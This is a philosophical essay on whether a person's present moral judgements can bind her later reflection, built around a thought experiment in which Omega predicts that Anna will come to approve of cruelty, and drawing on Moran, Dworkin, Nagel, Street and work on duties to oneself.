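# Whether Present Moral Judgements Can Bind Later Moral Deliberation

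## The question, its terms, and the Omega case

People change their minds about morality, and those who take the subject seriously usually expect to do so again. This raises the question of whether their present judgements place a real limit on what they can go on to conclude, or are only facts about their current psychology that they may later set aside. The question belongs partly to ethics, the study of what is right and wrong, and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true.

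### The case

Anna thinks that cruelty to the weak is wrong. She also suspects that she is mistaken about many moral questions, and she plans to spend years reading, arguing and reflecting to find out which. Before she begins, she meets Omega, a stock figure in thought experiments on internet forums about rationality. Omega is an alien intelligence that predicts human behaviour and has made no known errors. It usually appears in Newcomb's problem, where it decides how much money to put in a box by predicting whether the player will take only that box or a second one as well. Omega shows Anna the moral conclusions she would reach. After years of what she would sincerely call careful reflection, she would think that cruelty to the weak is permissible. She would hold this view calmly and regard her old one as confused.

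Anna recoils. She feels disgust, but she also rejects the conclusion and thinks that the later Anna has got something badly wrong.

Three details keep the case from becoming an easier one. Omega forecasts only what Anna would think if she went ahead undisturbed, because she would have no decision to make if nothing could alter her future. Omega also shows her the conclusion without the reasons, since she could simply assess the reasons today if she had them. Finally, Omega has a perfect record of predicting people, so it knows what Anna will think about cruelty, but the story gives us no grounds for treating it as a moral authority on the subject.

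The idea comes from the comments on *A Sketch of an Anti-Realist Metaethics*, a post by a user called Jack on LessWrong. One commenter had suggested that if there are no moral facts, a person's morality is just whatever morality she is disposed to construct, so nothing she ended up with could count as evil by her own standards. Another replied that the present person might well hate where her deliberations lead if Omega showed her in advance. He added that she could still make moral judgements today even if her long-run dispositions came from a random number generator. The first commenter granted this and asked whether there is a fact about what she should do on learning where her deliberations lead, or only a further disposition to do one thing or another. The second thought there was only a disposition, though a person who found the prospect abhorrent enough would presumably consider it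 moral to try to avoid it. This report adds Anna, her belief about cruelty and the variants below.

### Four ways the change could come about

Anna would experience those years as careful reflection, but Omega's forecast doesn't specify what would actually produce the predicted outcome. There are four distinct possibilities.

- **(a) A corrected factual error.** The creatures Anna had in mind as "the weak" turn out to feel nothing. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that it is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. Anna's principle may likewise survive the change intact, and what she gives up is a belief about the creatures.
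- **(b) An argument she has not heard.** The argument starts from premises that Anna already accepts, and she has never noticed where they lead. Carlsmith's parallel is Cindy, who tries to raise the average level of welfare and would switch to raising the total if she learned what the average view implies.
- **(c) An influence such as a drug or gripping rhetoric.** It changes Anna's mind without giving her a reason. She may reflect for years alongside it and credit the reflection with the result.
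- **(d) A route she could not understand.** The later Anna may have excellent grounds, but she cannot put them in terms that the present Anna could follow, a predicament that Carlsmith dramatises with "galaxy Joe", a vastly enhanced version of himself.

The line between (b) and (c) is not always clear. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would do the same to him. The book contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. One can describe it as brainwashing or as revealing a more compelling way of life, and after reading it he would favour the second description. Anna could face the same difficulty with a brilliant essay on cruelty. For now the four variants serve as pure cases, and Omega shows Anna the same picture in each.

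### What Anna can do

She can *defer*. In the strong form, she adopts the later view today because the later Anna will have thought longer. In a weaker form, she keeps her present view for now, carries on with her programme and accepts the conclusion when she reaches it. A commenter on a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong defended something close to the weaker form, arguing that the person at the start has no say in the outcome until she has gone through all the arguments, because her own values, followed through properly, may have implications she would find even more absurd. Another commenter imagined an eighteenth-century white man who refuses rights to black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. Like Anna, he recoils from where an argument is going, and he is wrong to. Some of the example's force comes from the reader already knowing which of the man's views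 was mistaken, whereas Anna does not know this about her own.

She can *resist*, by changing the course of her reflection or stopping it. Armstrong does this in the post, where he objects to a proposal to guide a future AI by the values that people would reach if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. He imagines a chain of selves, each remade by the one before, which ends in values he finds monstrous. He considers the reply that his own preferred path leads there, and answers that now he knows where it leads, he must change the path. Becoming more altruistic, learning more and growing all look good to him, and he cannot say which of them he should give up, only that he would have to give something up. If Anna resisted in this way, she would reject the result without being able to say what went wrong, because she would still approve of every step she can see on the way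 to it.

Or she can *suspend judgement* and ask how the change comes about. The blog Cold Takes distinguishes an ethics that has improved from one that has merely changed. The two can look alike in retrospect. A contributor to *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* pointed out that if a society's morals wandered at random, people looking back would still see their ancestors' values drawing closer to their own, and would be tempted to call it progress. The same writer thought individuals were somewhat better placed, since a person can generally expect her later views to owe more to reflection and experience than to propaganda. That presumption is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what her later views will be, but what Anna knows about hers is alarming enough that she may want to examine her own case before relying on it.

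Investigating the process would help Anna more in some variants than in others. She can check a fact, ask to hear an argument, or find out that there is a drug in the water. In variant (d), an accurate report of the process would barely help, because she could not follow it. Suspending judgement does not fully settle the matter either. If she keeps reflecting while she withholds judgement, she will still reach the conclusion when expected, but if she stops reflecting, she has in practice resisted it. She also still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

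### Three questions in one

It is tempting to treat all this as a single dispute about which Anna is right. But a person could accept one answer about the truth of the later view and still be unsure what to believe or do, so it helps to pull the dispute apart:

1. Is the later conclusion true?
2. Should Anna believe it now, on the strength of Omega's forecast?
3. May she prevent herself from reaching it?

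The drug case shows that these questions are separate. Anna should not believe the conclusion merely because a drug would make her believe it, and she may surely refuse the drug, much as she may refuse a drink that would make her violent. But she can't learn from either answer whether cruelty is permissible, because the drug would have the same effect whether or not it is.

What is true can differ from what Anna has good reason to believe. An argument she has not yet heard may be sound, but the mere forecast that it will persuade her may be a poor reason to accept its conclusion today. Her reflection may also be reliable enough in general that she ought to put considerable trust in its results, but go wrong this time, so that she has good reason to believe something false.

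The answers to the other two questions do not settle the question of prevention either. If Anna concludes that the later view is probably false, it does not follow that she may burn her books, since reading them might also correct other mistakes of hers that harm people now. If she thinks the later view is probably true, she might still put off the reflection for a few years if she has a frightened child in her care, because the view could be false and acting on it could seriously wrong the child.

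### Terms

A *moral judgement* is a person's view that something is right, wrong, good or bad. The term covers both her state of mind and the claim she makes. Anna's present state of mind will have passed by the time she reaches her conclusion, but she will still be able to accept or deny the claim that cruelty is wrong.

A *psychological disposition* is a tendency to approve, disapprove, feel or choose in certain ways, and one can describe it fully without saying whether it is correct. Anna has a disposition to condemn cruelty. If Omega is right, she also has a disposition, so far hidden from her, to come to approve of it as she reflects. Both dispositions are hers, and one could describe them completely without saying which she should follow.

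A *normative fact*, if there are such facts, is a fact about what there is reason to do or value. The forum primer *What is Metaethics?* begins by distinguishing the question of what is right from the question of what people think is right. Omega answers the second kind of question, about one person at one future date.

A judgement or standard has *normative authority* when a person ought to be guided by it. People can also be guided by things that lack this authority. An addict can act on a craving all day without having any reason to, and Anna might act on her recoil in the same way. How strongly she feels it does not determine whether it has authority.

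*Binding* means limiting what a later self may conclude or do. The limit can be causal, as when Anna has a friend take away her books. It can be rational, if it would be unreasonable for the later Anna to abandon the judgement. It can also be moral, if it would be wrong for her to act against the judgement, as it might be to break a promise. Causal binding doesn't show that a judgement binds rationally or morally, because taking away Anna's books would protect a bad judgement as well as a good one.

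### Five accounts of what would make the conclusion true

Philosophers disagree about whether there are normative facts and what such facts depend on, and they use the labels for these positions in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* quotes Crispin Wright's remark that a philosopher who declares herself a realist has, for most audiences, done little more than clear her throat. Jack's post, for example, defines moral realism as the thesis ∃x((x ⊂ IM) ∧ (x = M)), where IM is the set of sentences in an ideal description of the world and M is a complete account of morality. Read literally, the formula could allow a morality made up entirely of facts about human preferences, which many people who use the word "realism" mean to rule out. Jack resists that reading because he thinks a description of someone's preferences lacks the motivating force of a moral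 judgement. The narrower usage, which excludes such a morality, is more helpful for Anna's case.

*Realism* is the view that some moral claims are true, and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks or would think about them. It does not guarantee that the recoil is correct. *Alienation and meta-ethics* observes that, on some versions of realism, it could turn out that a person should do something wholly foreign to everything human beings care about, such as maximise the amount of helium.

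*Idealising subjectivism* ties value to the person instead. In Carlsmith's formulation, something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealising procedure, such as gaining full information or reflecting at length. The word "because" separates this view from realism. A realist could also expect an ideal thinker to value the right things, but would say that she values them because they are valuable. If Anna's years of reflection are the right sort of procedure, the values she ends with set the standard for her, but if variant (c) is true, her reflection is presumably not the right sort.

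*Constructivism* is the view that normative truths are what follows from a practical point of view, and that none hold independently of every point of view. Anna would need to know whether permission for cruelty follows from her present values or only from those she would hold after some of them had changed.

*Quasi-realists* hold that moral judgements express attitudes, and that on this basis people can still earn the right to talk of moral truth and error. Anna can therefore say that cruelty would remain wrong even if she came to approve of it, and she thereby expresses her present attitude towards that possibility. Jack, who argues for a broader anti-realism, similarly judges that causing suffering would not become moral if he came to believe he should do it and enjoyed it. He concedes that others may not share this judgement and that someone ought to test it. If everyone did share it,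 that would show how people assess their possible future selves, but a critic could still ask why the later self should accept the assessment.

*Error theorists* think that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that all of them fail, much as atheists think of claims about gods. They can agree with the later Anna that cruelty is not wrong, but only because they think nothing is right or wrong. On their view, she would have learned nothing about cruelty in particular.

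## A judgement as a state of mind and as a claim

When Anna judges that cruelty to the weak is wrong, she is in a certain state of mind, and she also makes a claim about cruelty. A psychologist could study the state without having any opinion about cruelty. He might trace it to gentle parents, or to a capacity for sympathy that humans share with other primates. Anna is normally concerned with the claim, so she asks whether cruelty is wrong and thinks about what it does to those who suffer it.

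So one can look at her judgement from outside, as a fact to explain, or from inside, as an answer to a moral question. The question "Why do you think cruelty is wrong?" is ambiguous between the two. One could answer with a cause, such as "Because my mother was kind", or with a ground, such as "Because it makes helpless creatures suffer". Both answers may be correct, and the cause does not replace the ground.

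### How a person knows what she thinks

The philosopher Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* is about the difference between knowing one's own mind and knowing someone else's. Its central idea is *transparency*, a term he takes from Roy Edgley. A person who wants to know whether she believes something normally considers whether it is true. In an example Moran borrows from Gareth Evans, a person who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war thinks about the state of the world, not about herself. In the same way, Anna learns what she thinks about cruelty by thinking about cruelty.

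Moran's point concerns the considerations that Anna should use in answering whether she believes that war will come. He accepts that this question differs from whether war will come, and Anna knows that she could be mistaken. He also accepts that transparency can fail. A woman in psychoanalysis may learn from her dreams, her behaviour and her analyst's interpretations that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She is sure that she has the attitude, yet when she asks herself whether the parent did abandon her, her answer is no. She can report the anger, as she might report a stranger's, but she cannot *avow* it, which for Moran would mean stating it on the strength of what she thinks about the parent.

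Part of his case rests on a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The moral version, "Cruelty is wrong, but I don't believe that it is", is just as odd. The oddity disappears if the second half is in the future tense. "Cruelty is wrong, and in ten years I shall believe that it isn't" is coherent, and it is roughly what Anna thinks once Omega has shown her the forecast. She can treat her later belief much as she would another person's, and ask whether to trust it. She can't treat her present belief in quite that way, because having it means she regards the question as settled, and if she came to distrust it she would to that extent have stopped holding it.

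Two of Moran's critics, Heal and Reginster, asked what is supposed to be wrong with being a spectator of oneself, and whether a person who takes that stance must be evading responsibility for her attitudes. Moran takes up both questions in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*. The stance looks sensible in Anna's situation, since she will never discover a drug in the water by thinking about cruelty. Corbi (2007) objects that Moran separates the two attitudes too sharply, and that much of the interplay he describes between them happens within deliberation. This seems true of Anna. If she notices that she has always been squeamish about blood, she may go back and check whether squeamishness accounts for her view, and that check is part of her thinking about cruelty. She makes a mistake only if she treats a finding about herself as an answer to the moral question.

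### The argument and its mirror image

The case for thinking that present judgements do not bind can now be put in three steps.

1. That Anna judges cruelty to be wrong is a psychological fact.
2. No psychological fact by itself settles what is wrong.
3. So Anna's judging cruelty to be wrong does not settle what she should later conclude about it.

Step 1 is true if "judges" refers to Anna's state of mind. It implies nothing about the claim that cruelty is wrong, which is not about Anna or her opinions.

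The support for step 2 is that someone could know everything about Anna's feelings and still sensibly ask whether cruelty is wrong. The words "by itself" are needed because the suffering of a cruel person's victims is also a psychological fact, and surely a relevant one, but it shows that cruelty is wrong only together with the moral claim that it is wrong to make creatures suffer like that. Step 2 also allows judgements to be evidence. A doctor's judgement that a mole is malignant doesn't make it malignant, but it is evidence that the patient would be foolish to ignore.

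There is a small gap between step 2, which is about what is wrong, and step 3, which is about what Anna should conclude. Closing it requires the assumption that having made up her mind gives her no separate reason to stay with the result, of the kind a promise might give. We assume this for now.

The argument then looks sound, but it establishes less than people tend to conclude from it. It shows that "I judge that cruelty is wrong" can't settle the question for the later Anna. But if transparency describes her correctly, the present Anna never relied on that fact about herself. Her ground was what cruelty does to the weak, and the argument doesn't affect that ground. Someone who moves from step 3 to "so nothing Anna now thinks about cruelty limits what she may conclude" has switched from her state of mind to the claim that cruelty is wrong. If that claim is true, any later conclusion that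 contradicts it is false, whatever anyone's state of mind.

The same reasoning applies to the conclusion that Omega shows her. That she would judge cruelty permissible after years of reflection is a psychological fact about a later time, so by step 2 it settles nothing about what is wrong. It also does not settle what she should conclude now. Someone who tells Anna to discount her present view because it is only psychology, and to adopt the later one instead, applies step 2 to her present judgement but not to her later one. He may have a good reason, since the later Anna may have corrected a factual error or heard a better argument, and then the forecast could be evidence. But he must then appeal to how she reached her later view, because the mere fact that she will hold it has the same standing as the mere fact that she holds her present one.

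Anna's two judgements do not feel equal to her, because she reasons *from* her present belief and only *about* the later one. This gives her no advantage over her later self, who in ten years will reason from the belief that cruelty is permissible and look back on today's view as a fact about someone she used to be. Each has to reason from the beliefs she holds at the time, so neither can cite this as a reason for the other to give way.

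### Subjectivists and the second step

Subjectivists would reject step 2, because they hold that facts about a person's psychology settle what is right and wrong, at least relative to her. *Does Empirical Moral Psychology Rest on a Mistake?* (Clipsham 2012) describes Jesse Prinz as holding that a moral claim can be true for someone with one set of sentiments and false for someone with another. On this view, Anna's dispositions to feel would make it true, relative to her, that cruelty is wrong.

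This gives her present judgement the authority that the argument denied it, but only for as long as her sentiments last. Once the later Anna has lost them, it will be true relative to her that cruelty is permissible, and neither she, in concluding so, nor the present Anna, in denying it, will have made a mistake. Prinz can therefore reject step 2 and still reach something like step 3. On his view the two Annas do not contradict each other, just as two people do not when one says "I am hungry" and the other says "I am not". That is hard to reconcile with the present Anna's reaction, since she takes herself to be rejecting exactly what the later Anna affirms.

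More elaborate subjectivists consider more than a person's present sentiments. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) describes a view on which a person has a reason if the judgement that she has it would be among her evaluative judgements in *reflective equilibrium*, the state she would reach by adjusting her judgements until they fit together. Whether Anna has a reason then depends on her attitudes as a whole. Her present judgement about cruelty does not make itself true, because it might not survive the adjustment. Street points out that realists and their opponents agree that a judgement does not become true just because someone makes it, but disagree about whether any evaluative truths hold independently of the whole set of attitudes that people have or would have on reflection.

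So a subjectivist of this kind can accept that Anna's present judgement doesn't settle the matter, while denying step 2 as a general principle. The subjectivist can also break the symmetry. If the later Anna is in reflective equilibrium, her judgement that cruelty is permissible does settle the question relative to Anna, and her present judgement has to give way. This is the best subjectivist case for deferring, provided the years of reflection were of the right sort.

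Psychologists could not vindicate any of these views just by studying how people judge. Prinz thinks that the evidence supports relativism, and Clipsham quotes him as saying that philosophers are "hostage to empirical fortune". Clipsham himself argues that theories about the nature of moral judgement carry moral commitments, and that even the question of which empirical findings bear on them is a moral one. He traces the opposite assumption to a 1950 exchange between Richard Brandt and C. L. Stevenson. Brandt objected that Stevenson's emotivism, the theory that moral judgements express emotions, led to implausible moral claims about which considerations give people reasons. Stevenson answered that he was only trying to understand what goes on in ethics, and that the inquiry was not itself normative.

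Prinz's relativism seems hard to defend in that way. If a person's sentiments fix what is right relative to her, then cruelty is permissible relative to a thoroughly callous man just because he doesn't mind it. Anna would call that a moral claim, and she thinks it is false. She may be wrong, but an experiment showing that people's feelings drive their judgements would not show that she is, because she could accept the result and still think that some people's feelings mislead them.

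### What "merely" adds

Everyone agrees that Anna has a disposition to judge as she does. A mathematician has a disposition to accept that 7 + 5 = 12, and nobody takes this to count against the sum. People who want to set Anna's judgement aside often say that it is *merely* a disposition, and "merely" could add either of two denials. They might mean that there is nothing for the disposition to be right or wrong about. Or they might accept that there is a truth about cruelty, but deny that whatever produced Anna's disposition had any connection with it. Neither denial follows from the fact that she has the disposition, so either one needs a further argument.

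Ronald Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, argues that nobody can establish the first denial from outside morality. His target is a sceptic he calls *archimedean*, who claims to stand outside a whole body of belief and judge it from premises that don't depend on it. This sceptic agrees that genocide is wrong and denies only that it is "really" wrong. He presents this denial as a philosophical claim that leaves everyone's moral convictions unchanged.

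Dworkin doubts that there is any such extra thing to deny. Imagine a speaker who says that abortion is wrong, then adds that he is not just venting his emotions, that his opinion is true, and that it describes what morality really demands. Dworkin thinks these additions only repeat the moral claim more insistently, so one cannot reject them and keep the original. He makes a similar objection to Richard Rorty, who accepts that mountains existed before people did but denies that Reality as It Is In Itself contains any. Either Rorty's denial has its ordinary meaning and contradicts what he accepts, or he has given it some special meaning and it is unclear whom he is disagreeing with.

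Dworkin allows for *internal* scepticism, which rests on a moral view of its own. Someone who concludes that morality is empty because there is no God assumes that only a divine will could give it a basis. Someone who reaches the same conclusion because the laws of nature determine all behaviour usually assumes that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not help. These are substantive positions with consequences for how to act. Dworkin rejects only scepticism that claims to have no moral premises and no moral consequences.

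Suppose a friend tells Anna that her view of cruelty is merely a disposition, and that she may therefore drop it. If by "may" he means that she would do nothing wrong by becoming a person who approves of cruelty, he has taken a moral position on cruelty and owes her a moral reason for it, which a description of her psychology does not provide.

Dworkin's argument works less well against an error theorist who draws no practical conclusion. Dworkin imagines a dispute in which one person says abortion is forbidden, another says it is mandatory, and a third says it is permissible. A fourth says they are all mistaken because moral judgements cannot be true or false. Dworkin holds that the fourth position has the same practical implications as the third. An error theorist can reply that calling abortion permissible is also a mistake, so he has given nobody permission for anything. Perhaps the two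 would behave much alike, but that does not show that they make the same claim. The friend in Anna's case cannot give this reply, because he wanted to give her permission.

Thomas Nagel reaches a similar view from the standpoint of someone making a decision. In a passage from *The Last Word*, reproduced in the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Nagel on Ethics*, he argues that once people can recognise their own desires and motives, they have to choose whether to act on them, and that this choice presents them with an evaluative question. Anna has to decide what to do about her two dispositions, the present one to condemn cruelty and the dormant one to approve of it. If someone tells her that whatever she decides will only be the working of a third disposition, he may have predicted her decision correctly, but he has given her no basis for making it. The commenter on Jack's post who thought there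 was only a disposition to do one thing or another was right that there would be one, but he was describing Anna from outside, which does not help her choose.

Nagel adds that the claim that such questions are meaningless has to compete "head-to-head" with particular moral claims and their grounds. Anna should therefore ask whether she has better reason to believe that cruelty is wrong or to believe a theory on which nothing is wrong. The theory is not obviously better supported, since philosophical arguments that general have a poor record and she can defend her belief by pointing to what cruelty does.

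Even if Anna cannot avoid the question, it may have no answer independent of her. A person might be unable to stop asking what her life is for even if it has no purpose. Nagel does not claim otherwise. In the passage that *Thomas Nagel on Ethics* reproduces, he compares moral reasoning with early science, when nobody had any guarantee that speculation about the cosmos would lead to objective truth. Only the attempt could show whether it did, and he thinks the same is true of ethics. This is a reason to continue the inquiry from inside, but it offers little reassurance about where the inquiry will end, which was what worried Anna.

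### Evolution and the causes of moral judgement

"Merely" can also mean that the causes of Anna's judgement had nothing to do with its truth. Nagel offers one answer in *Ethics as an Autonomous Theoretical Subject*. Biologists could explain a great deal of ethics if it were only a pattern of behaviour accompanied by emotions. But if ethics is an inquiry with its own standards of justification, a biological explanation of it will be about as useful as a biological explanation of mathematics. Street's argument is harder to dismiss in this way, because she grants that people reason about ethics and asks where they got their premises.

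Her target is realism about value in general, which includes moral realism. Such a realist can allow that attitudes are sometimes relevant. Hitler would not have been morally depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, so whether he was depraved depends on what he valued. But given what he valued, the realist thinks he was depraved regardless of the stance he or anyone else takes towards that fact.

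Street starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to seek the danger out, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. People across times and cultures tend to judge that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help with help. Chimpanzees also appear to experience some of these actions as called for, such as helping another chimpanzee that has groomed them or shared food.

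On Street's account, natural selection influenced moral judgements indirectly, since it is implausible that anyone inherits a fully worded judgement. Selection shaped more basic tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, and these tendencies shaped the judgements that people came to put into words. If human beings had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for, and the considered morality of the species would presumably have been different too. Street admits that this is speculation, and she presents her argument as conditional on its being roughly right.

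The realist must say how these evolutionary influences relate to the independent truths. If he says that they are unrelated, then, according to Street, forming values under the pressure of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would reach the truth only by luck, and most of our evaluative judgements would probably be mistaken.

Street accepts that people can change their values by reflecting on them, and that they have done so a great deal over the centuries. But she argues that people always assess a value by means of other values, which they hold fixed for the time being. If all of their values came from an influence unrelated to the truth, then the values they rely on are as contaminated as the one they are assessing.

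The realist may instead say that there is a relation, because grasping evaluative truths helped our ancestors to survive. Street calls this the *tracking account* and points out that it is a scientific hypothesis with a rival, the *adaptive link account*. On the rival account, judgements about reasons spread because they connected circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgement that one should help those who help one led people to cooperate, and cooperation benefited them whether or not the judgement was true. Street thinks this explanation is simpler and clearer, and that it better explains why people make the judgements they do. Artiga (2015) disagrees, arguing in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail.

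Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, offers a different realist reply. He argues that if a certain normative claim is true, the realist can accept the first horn of the dilemma, and if it is false, the realist can accept the second. Since the claim must be either true or false, the dilemma adds nothing to any worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

An example shows the appeal of this reasoning. Suppose that suffering is bad, and that selection made people averse to it and ready to judge it bad because animals that avoid injury have more offspring. Their judgement would be true, even though the badness of suffering would play no part in explaining why they made it. They would not have been lucky in the way a drifting boat is lucky to reach Bermuda, because selection would have pushed them towards that judgement anyway. Street could answer that the assumption that suffering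 is bad is itself one of the judgements under suspicion, so the realist is relying on the kind of judgement he is trying to defend.

The dispute is about whether a person may rely on any moral judgement while asking how reliable moral judgements are. If she may not, it is hard to see how she could ever defend them. It is also unclear why morality should be the only subject held to this standard. The seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the common response that, if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to accept. Those reasons presumably include the reasons for believing in natural selection. In Street's favour, a biologist who explains why people are good at seeing cliffs will mention cliffs, but it is much less clear that one who explains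 why people condemn cruelty has to mention its wrongness. The realist can reasonably keep his view, but he has to rest it on moral judgements that he cannot support from outside morality.

The evolutionary story may also fit Anna's own judgement less well. Kin selection and reciprocity explain why people are kind to their children and their allies. The weak are often neither, and they may be unable to return a kindness or avenge an injury. Street could say that concern for them grew, through reflection, out of tendencies that selection produced for other purposes. That is plausible, but it would mean that reflection contributes more to this judgement than to the love of one's own children, which makes the comparison with a reflex less apt.

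Even if Street's argument succeeds, it gives Anna no reason to prefer the later view. She will have reached that view by reflecting with the values she inherited, so if those values are distorted, the later view is too. Street takes her argument to count against realism, not to show that nothing is valuable, and she defends an account on which evaluative truth depends on people's attitudes. To favour one judgement over the other, Anna would need to discover something that bears on only one of them, for instance that only the later one came from a drug.

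### What the recoil is

A psychologist could treat Anna's recoil as a symptom, measuring her disgust and explaining it. The psychologist might learn a good deal about Anna's upbringing or her species, but could conclude nothing about cruelty from this. If Anna could say no more than the psychologist about her recoil, she would be like the woman in analysis, certain that she had an attitude but unable to endorse it.

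An emotivist would accept that the recoil is an attitude but deny that this makes it a mere symptom. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Michael Smith (2025) explains that, on this theory, people who make fundamental moral judgements express desires about how the world is to be, not beliefs about how it is. When two people disagree at that level, one of them needs a change of heart, since there is nothing for either to change her mind about. Anna and her later self would then be opposed like two people who want incompatible things. Smith reports that after the Second World War many philosophers found this account too concessive, because it left no room for rational argument in a fundamental moral disagreement between the Allies and the Nazis. Anna might well feel the same about her disagreement with her later self. Quasi-realists would also let her call the later view mistaken.

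From her own point of view, Anna recoils because she believes that cruelty is wrong and would be wrong even if she came to think otherwise. Dworkin counts judgements of this form as ordinary moral claims, such as the belief that abortion would be wicked even if no one thought it was. Anna's belief already covers the situation Omega describes, so being told that she will one day approve of cruelty does not refute it the way a black swan refutes the belief that all swans are white.

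Anna can check which kind of recoil she has by thinking about cruelty rather than about herself. The eighteenth-century man who recoiled from rights for women might have found, if he had thought honestly about women, that he had no objection he could endorse. Anna may find that the suffering of the weak still strikes her as a sufficient reason to object, in which case her recoil is part of a moral belief she can avow. Anyone who wants her to give up that belief will have to argue with her about cruelty, though the belief could still be false, and the later Anna may pass the same test with the opposite view.

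## What it would be to bind one's later self

The argument that present judgements do not bind assumed that having made up her mind about cruelty gives Anna no separate reason to keep to her judgement. A promise does give people such a reason. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house has a reason to turn up even if she now thinks he should have hired a van. If Anna's judgement worked like a promise, she would later have some reason to keep to it, however good her later arguments were.

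### Causal, rational and moral binding

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. Jon Elster made the story a standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, a person binds himself when he sets up some process in the outside world now to make a certain later choice more likely, so the binding is *causal*.

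*Rational* binding would be a demand for consistency over time. Suppose Anna decides in the morning to give up meat, then orders a steak that evening without learning anything new or reconsidering her decision. Nothing prevented her from ordering it. If she has gone wrong, it is because her choice conflicts with her decision and she has done nothing to reconcile them.

*Moral* binding is obligation, and an obligation is usually owed to somebody. In *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, Muñoz describes a man who promises to water someone's petunias. His duty concerns the petunias, but he owes it to their owner, and he wrongs the owner if he lets them die. Anna likewise owes other people many duties that concern herself. But nobody else has asked her to keep her present view of cruelty, so if the later Anna has a duty to keep it, she apparently owes that duty to her earlier self.

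Schaab points out in *Binding Oneself* that nobody can reason with a pair of handcuffs, whereas a duty binds a person through considerations that she could come to appreciate. So the friend who takes away Anna's books gives her no reason to disapprove of cruelty.

### Whether anyone can owe herself a duty

There is an old argument that nobody can. Hobbes used it in *Leviathan* (1651) to show that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so he was free of it all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes his general conclusion, "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", and finds the same worry in Kant. Marcus Singer gave the argument its modern form in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959). In outline, it runs:

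1. If Anna owes someone a duty, that person can release her from it.
2. In a duty to oneself, the person who owes the duty is also the person to whom she owes it.
3. Nobody has a duty from which she can release herself at will.

It follows that Anna has no duties to herself. Singer derives the claim about release from two premises, that a duty to someone gives that person a right and that anyone who has a right can give it up.

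Many of Singer's critics deny that the person owed a duty can always waive it. Kantians point to duties to value something properly. If Anna has a duty to love her neighbours because they matter, nobody can release her from it, since her neighbours cannot stop mattering at will. Muñoz objects that such duties are closer to moral advice, because nobody could enforce them. He is more sympathetic to the idea that some duties are too important to waive for trivial reasons. Someone who tortures a willing victim for fun still wrongs the victim, and perhaps a person could wrong herself in a similar way. But Muñoz admits that he has no theory of why such duties would be hard to waive.

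Other critics try to separate the self who owes the duty from the self to whom she owes it. Paul Schofield separates them by time. A young smoker will one day have damaged lungs, and from that later perspective she could legitimately demand that she stop smoking now. She can't waive the demand today, because she does not yet occupy that perspective. Muñoz replies that this would forbid reasonable trade-offs within a life, such as having one's wisdom teeth out to avoid worse pain later. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, objects more generally to dividing the self, arguing that a person has interests beyond those of her parts.

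Schofield's own examples mostly concern duties to a future self, but Anna needs a duty that her later self owes to her earlier one. As Schaab notes, an earlier self could grant a release only before the later self existed to be bound. The later Anna could therefore never be released, and neither could anyone else who had outgrown an opinion. A woman who was a committed racist at eighteen would owe it to her eighteen-year-old self to remain one. Schofield could answer that the eighteen-year-old's demand was never legitimate. That seems right, but it is illegitimate because racism is wrong. If Anna's demand is legitimate because cruelty really is wrong, then the duty depends entirely on the wrongness of cruelty, and owing it to her earlier self adds nothing.

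That leaves Hobbes's thought that someone who can release herself was never bound. G. A. Cohen's reply, which Muñoz adopts, is that the sovereign is bound until he repeals the law. A student who can drop a class whenever she likes still has to attend until she signs the form. Muñoz also tests the thought as a principle of logic. If ◊p means that p is permissible, Hobbes's claim becomes

◊◊p → ◊p,

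or, if it is permissible to make p permissible, then p is permissible already. But Muñoz may ask his neighbour Carol to lend him her bicycle, and he may ride it if she agrees. It does not follow that he may ride it without asking.

A harder problem is whether such a duty could give anyone a reason to act. Suppose Muñoz has promised a friend a lift from the airport and knows that the friend would gladly let him off. He thinks the promise gives him a reason not to stay at home without ringing first, but no reason to drive to the airport. He relies on a principle he calls *Stability*, which says that a consideration can be a reason against doing something only if it would keep its force even if one did it. He argues that a duty to oneself fails this test because choosing to act against it amounts to waiving it. He concludes that there can be real duties that give no reason to comply.

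Schaab finds that hard to accept, because people blame one another for breaking duties, and blame presupposes that the person had a reason to act otherwise. In his example, a painter called Francis destroys his masterpiece because his brother mocks it, and later blames himself. If destroying the painting also released him from any duty to preserve it, his self-reproach would make no sense. Schaab answers that releasing oneself is harder than changing one's mind. He cites Yuliya Kanygina, who contrasts a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado with a senior scientist who does so after weighing the risks. On Kanygina's account, only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. This seems the better view, since consent between two people also fails when one of them is drunk or has been careless.

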